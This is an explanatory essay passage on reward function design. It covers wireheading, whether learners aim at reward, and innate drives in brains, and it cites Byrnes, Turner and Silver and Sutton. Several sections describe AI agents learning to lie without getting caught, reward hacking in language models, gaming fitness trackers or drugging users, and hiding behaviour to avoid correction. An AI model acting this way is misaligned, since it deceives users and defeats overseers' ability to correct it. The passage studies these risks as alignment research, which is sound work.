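| Majority-vote reward | The label for each problem, but not the rule | Agreement with the most common answer |

The objectives of the last two systems are the least learned, even though these systems look the most independent because they need no answers from outside. A designer wrote each formula, and training changes only the model that the formula scores. DiscoRL learned much more of its own objective, although it depends on an outside reward throughout its discovery.

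## Does a learner come to want what its built-in reward measures?

DiscoRL's agents got better at Atari games because they were rewarded for scoring points, but that doesn't show they were trying to get points. A reward updates the learner, making some actions more likely and others less likely, and it may also be what the learner aims at. A learner aims at something if it changes its actions to keep getting that thing when circumstances change.

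A signal can change a learner's behavior without giving the learner a goal. In the comments on his post *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes quotes an account of experiments showing that insects can learn without their heads. In one experiment, researchers wired together two legs from different animals. Whenever the first leg straightened far enough to touch salt water, both legs got a shock, which stopped when the first leg bent. The researchers then tested each leg separately, and the first leg bent far enough to avoid the shock more often than the second. The shocks had changed the first leg's behavior, though a leg presumably isn't trying to do anything.

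### Lying and getting caught

Byrnes compares a punishment for lying with a punishment for getting caught lying. In practice they are the same, because the punishment only comes when somebody notices the lie, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second a bad one.

Suppose an AI agent gets a reward of 1 for telling a lie, loses 5 if it is caught, and gets 0 for telling the truth. If people catch 60 per cent of careless lies and 4 per cent of careful ones, a careless lie earns 1 − 3 = −2 on average and a careful one earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Training therefore removes the careless lies and encourages the careful ones. Doubling the penalty lowers the averages to −5 and 0.6, so a careful lie still earns more than the truth.

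If people caught every lie, "don't lie" and "don't get caught" would fit the agent's experience equally well, as "green" and "grue" fit the emeralds. The agent's inductive bias would then determine which rule it learned. But each successful lie is evidence for "don't get caught". In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that such an agent would eventually learn to behave well only when someone could catch it. The argument holds only if the agent gets away with some lies during training and keeps learning from them, which seems likely for a capable agent with human supervisors.

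Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. He thinks human social instincts work differently, because a thought alone can act as a punishment. In his example, a supernatural being offers to buy your spouse a bubble tea if you let it destroy a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever find out, but he expects people to refuse because thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself.

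### Would a learner seize its own reward signal?

If learners aim at the reward signal itself, a capable enough learner should try to take control of it. This is called wireheading, after the idea of a wire that stimulates the brain's reward circuits.

The can-collecting robot from the first section gets a reward of 1 for each can. Suppose a counter delivers the reward and has a button that adds 10. If the robot knows about the button and plans by searching for whatever produces the most reward, it will stop collecting cans and press the button forever.

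A robot that learns by trial and error may never get that far. Suppose it collects cans half of the time, stands idle half of the time, and presses the button once in a million steps. A common learning method changes the score for each action, on average, in proportion to:

probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward)

The average reward is about 0.5. The result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for collecting and 0.000001 × 9.5 = 0.0000095 for the button. The push towards collecting is about 26,000 times as strong, even though the button gives ten times as much reward.

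With unlimited training, the learner would probably still end up seeking the button. Byrnes points out that most reinforcement learning algorithms end up maximising reward if they have infinite time in a finite environment and explore all of it. In other conditions, the trained agent might not even represent the reward function, let alone care about it. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms optimise for reward. It cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that many do.

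People only sometimes come to want what their built-in reward measures. Some become addicted to drugs, but many refuse to try an addictive drug because they know how rewarding it would be. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes explains this as a conflict between the reward function and the learned value function. If the drug would give a reward of 10 but the person's value function puts it at −3, the person stays away and never receives the reward that would correct the estimate. Some people even change their own rewards to match their values, such as alcoholics who take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

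Byrnes warns that this is reassuring only from the person's point of view. A programmer who wrote a reward function would be alarmed if the agent edited it to suit its own aims, because the programmer could no longer predict what the agent would try to do.

### Reward as a cause of habits

Turner, who also argued that genes can't locate learned concepts, thinks trained agents typically don't come to pursue reward for its own sake. According to *Two notions of a goal*, his view is that reward "carves grooves" into an agent's dispositions, so it explains why the agent pursues what it does but isn't itself what the agent pursues.

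The robot collects cans by spotting them, driving over and closing its gripper. Each reward strengthens whatever produced those movements, which need not involve the counter. The robot could later find out about the button and have no reason to press it. It might even have a reason to avoid pressing it, because pressing would train it to press more and collect fewer cans.

This argument is weaker for a language model. Before its reinforcement learning begins, the model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat. If it writes better answers when it reasons about what the grader will reward, training can strengthen that reasoning too.

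*Two notions of a goal* accepts that agents rarely pursue reward as such, but argues that reward does more than shape them. It distinguishes target states, such as eating an ice cream, from a success metric, the quantity an agent uses to judge how valuable states are. An agent that keeps learning has to choose between using what it knows and exploring. If our robot collects five cans an hour on the ground floor, it has to weigh those cans against the chance of finding more upstairs. According to the post, this trade-off makes sense only if the agent is optimising some common measure. Evidence that brains compare different rewards on a single scale, such as Shizgal and Conover's work with rats, supports this view.

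But a robot that goes upstairs at random one hour in ten also explores, without comparing anything. Something still has to score what it finds there, as the regress argument requires for this kind of learner, but that score could shape the robot's behavior without the robot aiming at it. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how the learner works. A planner that searches for high predicted reward fits gwern's description, and a learner that repeats whatever worked fits Turner's.

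### Reward as evidence

In de Font-Reaulx's account, the reward signal updates the learner, but the learner aims at a different quantity, "basic value", which it can't observe directly. He compares the signal to the light reaching the retina, which the brain uses as evidence of how far away an object is.

In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ determines how much basic value the agent gets from each step:

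- u_θ(s, a, s′) is the basic value of taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The true value of θ is θ*.
- o is the signal that the agent receives after the step, with probability P(o | s, a, s′, θ).
- b(θ) is the probability that the agent gives to each possible θ, based on everything it has experienced.

After each signal, the agent applies Bayes's rule and rescales its probabilities to add up to 1:

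new b(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × old b(θ)

Its estimate of a state's value is an average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely it thinks they are:

V̂(s) = sum over θ of b(θ) × V*_θ(s)

V*_θ(s) is the long-run basic value that the best policy would achieve if θ were true. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal always equals the basic value. The estimates converge on the right answer if the agent's hypotheses include the truth and the signals aren't systematically misleading.

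The agent doesn't have to use Bayes's rule. It can use the mouse's update rule with o in place of the reward. This also converges, for a learner that stores a separate value for each state, if the signal is right on average:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

Suppose basic value depends on healthy eating. An apple is worth 0.6, and its taste produces a signal of 0.4 or 0.8 equally often, so the errors cancel out over many apples. A doughnut is worth 0.2, but its sweetness always produces a signal of 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.5, the doughnut's estimated value rises from 0 to 0.45, 0.68 and 0.79 over the first three doughnuts, then continues toward 0.9. Eating more doughnuts makes the estimate worse because every signal is too high.

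An agent that reasons about its signals can sometimes correct for this. Suppose it thinks a food is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good food tastes sweet 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent. A sweet taste raises the probability that the food is good to 0.8. If the agent then learns that an electrode caused the taste and would have done so with any food, the taste is no longer evidence about the food, and the probability returns to 0.5. De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't wirehead, because it would only be creating misleading evidence for itself.

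The forum post *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* gives a similar example. Someone enjoys a Mexican dish called escamoles, then learns that it is ant larvae and feels disgusted. They decide that the disgust comes from a built-in aversion to eating insects and is weak evidence of what they value, so they partly discount it. They might also raise their opinion of the dish after hearing that it is healthy, without receiving any new reward. It is not obvious how ordinary reinforcement learning would account for either change.

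This protection against wireheading depends on the agent knowing where its signals come from. The simpler update rule has no term for their source. Its arithmetic is the same whether we call o a reward or evidence of one, so a robot that used it would learn from the button as readily as from the cans. De Font-Reaulx's theory therefore makes a practical difference only for agents that can also reason about the causes of their rewards.

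A commenter, paul_dfr, distinguished rewards that constitute value from rewards that are only evidence of it. Byrnes, who defines a reward function by its place in an algorithm, asked him for examples of algorithms of each kind. The commenter gave the mouse's rule as an example of the first. He knew of no well-known algorithm that was clearly of the second kind, though he thought some Bayesian methods could be adapted. He also suggested that an agent that doubts its rewards would hesitate to do anything irreversible, since later evidence might show it was wrong about what was valuable.

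It's also unclear what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in a mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation. He imagines a man called Kurt who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain what Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* similarly compares human values to a fictional character we see only on a screen, with reward signals as the screen.

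That may be enough to explain Kurt's behaviour, but the convergence result needs a true θ*. In the doughnut example, we stipulated that health provided one. If nothing determines the true basic value for a real person, we can't say that sweetness misleads them about it. The agent also needs some unlearned assumption about how signals relate to basic value, or a sweet taste would not be evidence of anything. The theory therefore still has a built-in standard, but part of it is in how the agent interprets the signal.

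### Caribou, sugar and a boat race

Evolved drives can lead to the wrong behavior when the environment changes. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) describes caribou that time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Climate change has put the two out of step, but the caribou still migrate by day length. Similarly, people have innate drives to eat calorie-dense food, save energy and seek approval. Processed sugar, sedentary entertainment and social media now satisfy these drives in ways that can be harmful.

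In these cases, a drive no longer achieves what it once did, but this doesn't show whether the animal aims at the reward. The caribou may have a fixed response to day length that involves little learning. Someone who keeps buying sweets might be after the pleasure, might like sweets for their own sake, or might have a misleading signal about what is good for them, so all three theories can explain the purchase.

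Chen and Macosko compare these cases to an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game. It circled endlessly to collect power-ups because that scored more points than finishing the race. They say that a powerful learner with a misaligned objective will "inevitably hack the reward", but some people turn down doughnuts and drugs, which suggests that "inevitably" is too strong. The circling also doesn't show that the boat's controller was aiming at points. We could test this by keeping the power-ups but moving the points elsewhere, then seeing which the boat follows before any further training.

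### What models learn from exploiting a reward

Language models that learn to cheat on one task can also cheat more on others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a task where they could get the reward by cheating, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited the tests in 3 per cent of cases before the training and 38 per cent after it. Qwen3-8B still did so in only 3 per cent of cases after training on example answers, but in 17 per cent after reinforcement learning.

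The exploits on HumanEval differed from those in the training task, so the models had learned something more general than a single trick. They may have learned to produce whatever will pass the visible tests, which is closer to reward than writing a good program is, but still isn't reward. The models also kept cheating in an evaluation separate from their training, as we would expect if reward had shaped a lasting disposition. But a model that aimed at reward might do the same if it couldn't tell the evaluation from training.

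Researchers could separate these explanations by telling a model that a working program will get no reward and a useless one will get full reward. A model that aims at reward should choose the useless program if it believes them. But a model might also choose it because it took the offer as an instruction, so the researchers would need to vary the wording and the task.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts small grid worlds, built to study safety in reinforcement learning, for language models. It concludes that reward exploits come from combining capable models with imperfect objectives, not from particular training choices. If so, better exploration or more accurate credit for each action may not be enough to prevent them. A learner can come to exploit a faulty reward without wanting reward for its own sake, as long as it finds the exploit and training strengthens it.

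### Are rewards from experience safer?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose that future agents should learn mainly from the measured consequences of their actions. A person who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty provides what the paper calls a grounded reward, while an expert who judges the recipe before anyone bakes it gives an opinion. Silver and Sutton argue that agents trained on experts' opinions can't discover strategies that the experts fail to appreciate.

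No single measurement suits every user, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine measurements to fit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", a simple version might be:

reward = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate

The agent tries to increase this reward, while the user's satisfaction adjusts the weights of the network that produces it. If the agent made too many paperclips, people would become concerned, and the network would change the reward before the problem became serious. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people revise the goals they set each other, and they acknowledge that it can't guarantee perfect alignment.

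Byrnes thinks the plan would fail. If a fitness tracker counts the steps, the agent could attach it to a paint shaker. With a weight of 0.1 per thousand steps, a real walk of 8,000 steps earns 0.8, while a shaker that registers 100,000 earns 10. If the user complains and the weight on steps falls to zero, the agent can still raise the sleep score by drugging the user. Byrnes compares the range of possible rewards to a "100-dimensional snake pit", where choosing cleverly doesn't help because every choice is bad. Rewarding the agent directly for the user's approval wouldn't help either, since the agent could obtain it by force.

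He accepts that trial and error works for now. If the boat circles, its designers can change the reward and train it again. In the comments he says he expects companies to reduce flagrant lying in current language models in the same way. He worries about agents that plan well enough to foresee a correction. Such an agent would treat the correction as an obstacle and might hide its behavior until nobody could stop it.

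Byrnes's examples describe what would maximise each reward, so they apply most directly to an agent that aims at reward or something close to it. If Turner is right, an agent trained on step counts might come to care about something else, perhaps even the user's health. Byrnes considers whether an agent could learn the wrong lesson from a flawed reward in a way that cancels out the flaw, but he sees no reason to expect that. He also supports his claim that every combination of measurements is dangerous with examples, not a proof.

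Silver and Sutton have more left to explain, however, because their plan gives no reason why the agent would come to want what the user wants. Their best hope is that it learns to respect complaints while it is still too weak to resist them. But complaints punish only the tampering that users notice, and punishing lies has the same problem. Silver said in a podcast that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needs an enormous amount of research.

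### A field of reward function design

Byrnes wants that research to become a field of its own. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may have only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. He sees a similar imbalance in neuroscience. Since human rewards sometimes produce compassion, he proposes studying how they do so and looking for AI rewards with the same effect.

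Part of his case is that people learn to drive in about 30 hours, while companies have spent 15 years and billions of dollars teaching machines to drive. One reader replied that learner drivers already have years of experience of the world, and that designers have adapted cars and roads to people for a century. Another agreed but concluded that rewards probably explain little of the difference. These replies weaken the comparison as a reason to expect brain-like AI, but they don't affect the argument about lying.

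A third reader thought language models needed the field too. This reader said researchers mostly study how the few existing methods (such as constitutional AI) work, and seldom try different rewards to see what models learn from them.

Some researchers would prefer an AI system to use people's behaviour to infer what they want. Byrnes told a commenter that this approach belonged in the field, but that he doubted it would solve the problems he worries about. The designers couldn't know in advance where the system would represent a person's values, which is the same problem Turner describes for genes. Byrnes also doubts that a very powerful system would be safe if it wanted whatever one person wanted at the moment.

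A commenter on *Reward Function Design* proposed making AI systems averse to risk, using a formula that gives less and less weight to further gains:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth and α sets how cautious it is. With α at 1, a certain payment of 2 is worth 0.86, while an even chance of a million or nothing is worth 0.5. An agent with these preferences would rather accept modest pay for honest work than gamble on seizing power. The commenter argued that this would work whatever else the agent valued and that the agent couldn't exploit the reward.

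But the calculation describes an agent that already has those preferences, whereas the commenter expects reward training to produce them. Byrnes had raised this difficulty about an earlier proposal, saying that designing a reward function and designing an agent's motivations are different tasks. He asked why we would use a reward at all if we could write the motivation we wanted as exact code and put it directly into the agent's planner.

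## How much has to be innate?

The regress argument doesn't establish how much must be innate, so both nativists, who think a great deal is innate, and their opponents can accept it. They disagree about how much is innate in people and animals, and what it consists of.

A genome could build in evaluators, such as a taste for sugar. It could also build in inductive biases, such as Quine's spacing of qualities, or knowledge, such as the fact that a ball still exists when it rolls behind a chair. Someone can think evolution supplied a lot of one and very little of the others.

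### Who thinks what is built in

Nativism about concepts is the oldest of these views. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates leads an unschooled slave boy through a geometrical proof and concludes that the boy must be remembering ideas from an earlier life. Gross and Rey, in *Innateness*, credit the linguist Noam Chomsky with reviving nativism in the 1960s. Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out the elaborate grammar they all quickly acquire. Cognitive scientists have since applied this "poverty of the stimulus" argument to knowledge of objects, numbers, animals, minds and morals.

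The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis argue that people are born with many concepts, and with many learning systems that each suit a particular subject. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued that AI needs something similar. In 2018 he listed ten things worth building in, including ways of representing objects, places and causes. He also pointed out that AlphaZero, a program famous for learning board games from scratch, started with the rules of each game and a method for searching through moves.

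Marblestone thinks the innate detail is mostly in the training signals. In Asterisk, he recalls proposing in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex for what a species needs to learn. He told Patel that some might switch on only at certain stages of development, together setting a curriculum. Machine learning researchers, by contrast, tend to choose mathematically simple losses.

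In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton took the opposite view. He observed that simple, general methods with a lot of computing power had repeatedly beaten systems full of hand-crafted detail. His claim is about what has worked in AI, so it doesn't show what evolution did. A general method also still needs a reward or a loss, as Sutton's own textbook makes clear.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, applied the learning-based view to people in an online exchange with Byrnes. He estimated that the value of information explains about 99 per cent of what people choose to look at, read and listen to. He attributed the rest to simple innate biases, such as liking sugar, fat and salt and disliking bitterness.

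Byrnes answered with the example of a young animal whose camouflage works against only one kind of background. If it stands somewhere else, a predator may eat it without warning, so it can't safely learn the right place by trial and error. An innate reward for some simple visual feature of the right background would solve the problem. Cannell accepted that such rewards were possible but doubted they explained much about human tastes.

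Byrnes and Cannell also disagreed about why babies attend to speech. Byrnes would bet that babies attend more to speech than to birdsong after equal exposure to both. A baby who understands neither can't know which will be more useful, so Byrnes thinks the preference must be innate. Cannell thought that speech holds a baby's attention because it has more structure to learn, and that a child who had grown up without hearing people speak would find it only somewhat more interesting than birdsong. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes adds that a learner with nothing but curiosity might study the shapes of clouds forever and ignore people.

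By the end of the exchange, Byrnes and Cannell agreed more than their slogans suggest. Byrnes accepted that curiosity is one of the innate drives, and Cannell accepted that innate circuits largely control where an infant looks. Byrnes guessed that describing the whole human objective would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (informal code written for people to read). Cannell found this reasonable but called it very simple compared with a brain full of evolved modules, so they disagreed partly about whether a few thousand lines is a lot.

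Cannell's 99 per cent is a share of choices, so it doesn't settle how much is innate. An innate fear that affects one choice in a thousand could still keep an animal alive.

| Who | Built-in evaluators | Built-in concepts and biases |
|---|---|---|
| Laurence and Margolis | Not their main concern | Many concepts and specialised learning systems |
| Marcus | Not his main concern | Ways of representing objects, places, causes and more |
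| Marblestone and Byrnes | Hundreds or thousands of drives and training signals | A general learner, perhaps with some built-in assumptions |
| Cannell | Mainly the value of information, with some simple biases | A general learner |
| Sutton, on AI | A reward from outside the learner | As little as possible |

Byrnes is therefore a nativist about rewards but not about concepts. He strongly opposes the idea that genes specify separate modules in the cortex for physics, plants and grammar. Even his "learning from scratch" requires innate learning algorithms, architecture and settings, such as how fast to learn.

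### What does "innate" mean?

Roughly, a trait is innate if it is present because of the genome and the individual didn't learn it. The first problem with this definition is the phrase "because of the genome". Every trait, including eye colour, depends on both genes and environment, and their contributions can't simply be added up. Similarly, nobody can say how many of the 1,200 square metres in a 30-by-40-metre field are due to its length.

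Gross and Rey mention a survey that found 27 candidate meanings of "innate". Khalidi (2015), in *Innateness as a natural cognitive kind*, reviews several of the more recent ones. The main proposals all have awkward cases:

| Proposal | A trait is innate if… | Awkward case |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability | genetic differences explain most of the variation in it | Having five fingers, since most people without five have had accidents |
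| Invariance | it appears across a range of environments | The belief that one has a nose, which everyone learns |
| Canalisation | its development is insensitive to a range of conditions | Skill at classifying animals, which may be canalised but partly cultural |
| Triggering | an experience much poorer in information than the trait can set it off | Cases in between, because triggering shades into learning |
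| Psychological primitiveness | psychology can't explain how it was acquired | Latin, if somebody could acquire it by swallowing a pill |

Heritability is the most misleading of these because it describes a population, not an individual. If 3 people in 100 lack a finger and all 3 lost it in accidents, the heritability of having five fingers is zero. The heritability of having a head is undefined because nobody lacks one.

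It is hard to sort traits into innate and learned. Gross and Rey mention a species of canary that can acquire its song either by learning or through a hormone. If a particular bird got its song from the hormone, it seems odd to deny that the song is innate just because the bird could have learned it.

Some critics conclude that scientists should stop using the word "innate". They compare it to "jade", which turned out to refer to two chemically different minerals that look alike. On this view, "innate" covers a "clutter" of unrelated properties, and people wrongly infer one from another. For example, they might see that a trait is heritable and conclude that experience can't change it.

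Khalidi replies that the properties form a cluster because they tend to cause or accompany one another. A trait that doesn't have to be learned is less likely to appear late, and one that only needs a trigger will probably develop in many different environments. These links have exceptions, but so do the links between the properties of a biological species or a disease, and scientists still find those categories useful. This is a good reason to treat early appearance as evidence that a trait is unlearned, as developmental psychologists often do, but not to treat the two as the same thing.

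An unlearned evaluator can also change during life. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and an animal's dominance over others can change the strength of innate drives. A reward that varies with circumstances therefore isn't necessarily learned.

### More kinds of cell, more kinds of reward?

One way to estimate how much evolution built in is to count the types of neuron in each part of the brain. Scientists expected the cortex to have many types because it handles the most complex thinking, and one researcher estimated that it might have as many as 1,000. Biologists later learned to measure which genes are active in millions of individual cells, and in 2023 several teams published maps of the whole mouse brain.

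The maps contain thousands of types of neuron. Chen and Macosko's review finds the greatest variety in deep structures, including the brainstem, hypothalamus and pallidum. Areas of the cortex mostly repeat the same types with small variations, even though one area may process sounds and another faces. The cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus are similarly repetitive.

Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law:

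number of types = c × (number of neurons)^k

Here c is a constant and k is the scaling exponent. They report that k is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. With an invented exponent of 0.5, a region with 100 times as many neurons as another would have 10 times as many types, and so 10 times as many neurons per type. With an invented exponent of 1.5, it would have 1,000 times as many types, and so a tenth as many neurons per type.

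They explain this by how the two subsystems grow. A general learner can store more if it gets more copies of the same parts, much as a language model improves with more weights. The human cortex grew to twice the size of a chimpanzee's in about six million years, mostly by copying. Innate reactions can't grow this way, because each one, such as itching or nausea, needs its own rule with its own inputs, outputs and timing.

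From this, Chen and Macosko infer that the steering subsystem contains a complex reward function with a long list of pleasures and aversions. Other experiments support part of this inference. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells produces thirst, itching, nausea or a hunger for air. In a few human patients, electrical stimulation in or near these regions has caused despair, shame or reckless generosity.

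Their comparison with AlphaZero supports their case less well. AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, so complex skill doesn't require a complex reward. They argue that survival is different because an animal has many ways to fail and no second chance, whereas AlphaZero could lose any number of games and keep learning.

Patel wondered why each reward would need its own type of cell. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault addresses this question in an essay excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Cell types*. He had long considered cell types an "implementation detail", but came to think they help explain how genes encode rewards.

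Growing neurons find their partners partly by the molecules on other cells, so separate innate connections often need cells with different molecular labels. Suppose genes are to connect salt detectors to a circuit for approaching and heat detectors to a circuit for withdrawing. If the two kinds of detector carried the same molecules and sat side by side, no rule could connect each kind to the right circuit.

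But the same is true of innate connections that have nothing to do with reward. Swallowing, one of Chen and Macosko's examples, requires a brainstem circuit to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing. The circuit doesn't need to score anything, and they say the steering subsystem runs hundreds of such patterns.

Even a single small structure can mix the two jobs. Li, Butler and colleagues (2026) mapped the neurons in the paraventricular nucleus, part of the mouse hypothalamus. One group reduces eating, and mice gained weight when the researchers silenced it. Other neurons send signals to the spinal cord, and some of these probably help control the sympathetic nervous system, which speeds up the heart.

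Cell types can also be diverse in parts of the brain where we wouldn't expect to find rewards. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* (2026) found that the white matter of the mouse brain, which is mostly nerve fibres, has 61 per cent of the cell type diversity of the whole cerebral cortex.

The number of cell types is a poor estimate of the number of rewards, because one type could contribute to several rewards and one reward could need several types. The cell-type maps are good evidence that genes specify a lot of specific machinery in the deep brain, but not of how much of it evaluates anything. Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring their two-subsystem concept, so their interpretation of the cell counts isn't independent of his theory, though the counts themselves are.

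### How much could a genome hold?

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording just one bit for each, such as whether it is strong or weak, would take 100 trillion bits, nearly 17,000 times what the genome can hold. Recording which neurons each synapse connects would take even more.

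Genes can't contain a list of an adult's synapses. If knowing French depends on the detailed pattern of billions of connections, most of that pattern has to come from somewhere other than the genes.

The calculation rules out long lists, but not short rules with large effects. For example, the rule "connect each cell of type A to the nearest thousand cells of type B" could specify billions of synapses. The calculation also doesn't show that learning supplies everything the genome leaves open. Some of it could be set by chance, like the random starting weights of an artificial network.

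The limit hardly matters for small brains. The worm *C. elegans* has about 7,000 synapses and a genome of 100 million base pairs. That is almost 29,000 bits per synapse, which is more than enough to list every connection. The human genome is only 30 times as long, but the human brain has about 14 billion times as many synapses.

The genome's capacity also places little limit on innate rewards. *Book review*, a discussion of a book about the hypothalamus, offers a low-confidence guess that a fairly complete description of the human hypothalamus would need a few thousand lines of pseudocode. If it took 3,000 lines of 50 characters, at 8 bits per character, the total would be 1.2 million bits, or 0.02 per cent of the genome's capacity. Genes don't store pseudocode, and they also have to build the rest of the body, but a list of drives a hundred times as long would still take up only 2 per cent.

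A commenter on the same post had once thought that people might be born with an interest in particular sports. After reading Byrnes, the commenter looked for simpler innate elements, such as an interest in fast-moving objects, that could lead to a love of some sport after a lot of learning.

Some people have also tried to infer a limit on the number of cell types from the number of genes. In a discussion on LessWrong, one participant argued that a few thousand types of neuron is about what we should expect from 20,000 genes. halvorz, a commenter with a background in virology, objected that cells differ in their combinations of active genes. Thirty genes that can each be on or off allow more than a billion combinations. If a cell uses 3,000 out of 15,000 genes, the number of combinations has more than 3,000 digits.

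The other participant asked why a genome would produce a billion types in this way. halvorz replied that something like it does happen. Certain proteins appear on neurons in varied combinations, which help each neuron recognise its own branches and avoid connecting to itself.

Both arguments are partly right. A genome can easily produce many combinations of those proteins, but the proteins label neurons and don't give each one a different job. Selection builds and preserves an innate job only if the job is useful enough, and this probably limits evolution more than the number of available combinations does. The same limit applies to rewards. Although a genome has room for thousands of them, that isn't evidence that it contains thousands.

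### Raising chicks and networks in the same room

Experimenters can test directly whether an ability needs a certain kind of experience by raising animals without that experience. Khalidi describes a 2008 study in which Chiandetti and Vallortigara raised chicks in circular, rectangular or C-shaped cages. They then tested whether the chicks could use the shape of an enclosure to regain their bearings. Chicks from all three kinds of cage did equally well, even though those from circular cages had seen few or no long and short walls meeting at right angles.

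The researchers concluded that the ability needs minimal experience of such walls, or none. Khalidi counts this as the typical evidence for triggering. But minimal experience doesn't rule out learning, because a very efficient general learner might need only the experience the test itself provides. We can't tell from the chicks alone how much a general learner could do with so little.

Researchers can test how much has to be innate by giving an artificial network the same experience as a newborn animal. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood did this in 2023 for the ability to recognise an object from new angles. In earlier experiments, newborn chicks had grown up in chambers where they saw a single object on a screen. The team built virtual copies of the chambers, recorded what a moving animal would see there, and trained networks on these images alone. The networks had a general architecture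 and a loss function that trained them to represent images close together in time as similar.

The networks then recognised the object from new angles, as the chicks had. This is good evidence against one poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, that a chick's visual experience is too poor to teach it how objects look from different sides. A general learner with no built-in concept of an object can learn this from the same experience, although that doesn't prove that chicks learn it the same way.

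The comparison also leaves out evaluation. A chick walks up to the object because imprinting has made it attractive. The networks had nothing that would make them approach an object, and the researchers used labelled examples to train a further classifier to extract answers from them. Other experiments have found that chicks raised in the dark prefer things that resemble a hen's head and neck, or that move like an animal. They could hardly have learned this in the dark, so the preference is a better candidate for innate content than the ability to recognise objects.

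### Grammar from text

Chomsky's argument about grammar faces a similar test in language models. English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child could explain this by either of two rules:

- Move the first "is" in the sentence.
- Move the "is" of the main clause.

Both rules give "Is the dog hungry?", just as "green" and "grue" both fit the emeralds. They give different questions for "The dog that is barking is hungry". Moving the first "is" gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", while moving the main one gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Chomsky thought that children hear very few sentences that would distinguish the rules, yet they hardly ever move the wrong "is". He inferred that they are born expecting rules to depend on a sentence's structure rather than its word order.

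Language models get such questions right, though nobody built grammar into them. They learned it from text by predicting the next word, which refutes the strong claim that no general learner could acquire grammar from examples alone.

Large language models don't refute Chomsky's argument that children need innate knowledge to learn language, because his argument is about how little data children need, and the models get far more. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words. A child who hears 10 million words a year will have heard 100 million by the age of ten, about 1/150,000 as much.

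Researchers have since narrowed this gap. The BabyLM competition limits entrants to training a model on at most 100 million words. In 2023, the best models picked the grammatical sentence in more than 80 per cent of pairs in a standard test. So a large part of grammar can be learned without trillions of words, though most children master the basics after hearing far fewer than 100 million.

Text written by people could also reflect some of their innate biases. If children find certain kinds of grammar hard to learn, those kinds will tend to disappear over generations. The languages that remain will suit children's biases, and a model can learn them without having those biases itself. If so, a model's success in learning English is weaker evidence than it seems about what had to be innate in the first speakers.

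Chomsky and others also objected that language models would learn impossible languages just as easily as real ones. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small models on English and on versions altered to be unlike any human language, for example by shuffling the words. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently. A general architecture therefore has some useful bias, even though nobody designed it around a theory of grammar.

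The designers of these models chose language as the thing to be learned by giving them only text and a loss for predicting it. A baby hears speech along with traffic, dogs and running water, so something has to make it attend to the speech. *Two subsystems* cites evidence that the brainstem draws newborns' attention to faces and speech. A learning-based account of grammar could therefore be right even if an innate drive starts the learning.

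### Thirty hours of driving lessons

Byrnes's comparison between learner drivers and driverless cars may not show that humans have better rewards. As readers of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* objected, learner drivers also have prior experience and roads built for people.

A 17-year-old learning to drive has already spent about 99,000 hours seeing, moving and avoiding collisions, assuming 16 waking hours a day. Thirty hours of driving lessons add 0.03 per cent to that. Evolution also shaped the learner's eyes and reflexes before birth.

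Learning to drive also depends on the roads. One reader remarked that many early motorists, who didn't have modern roads, did things that would look insane today. Two obstacles that another reader pointed out have nothing to do with a person's reward function: a blind person can't realistically learn to drive safely on present roads, and an immigrant who speaks no English can't pass the British theory test without learning English or Welsh.

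A better learning algorithm could also explain the difference, as Marblestone himself says in the interview with Patel. A language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it, but perhaps each area of the cortex can predict any part of its input from any other part. A learner like that could learn more from each hour of driving with the same reward.

Learning to drive provides almost no evidence about innate rewards until someone varies the reward and holds everything else constant. Engineers could train two copies of a network with the same prior experience on the same simulated roads. One copy would get a reward only for arriving safely, while the other would also get penalties for approaching the kerb, for objects that loom quickly and for sharp braking. If the second copy needed far fewer hours of training, the difference would be due to the reward.

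### Which findings would favour each side?

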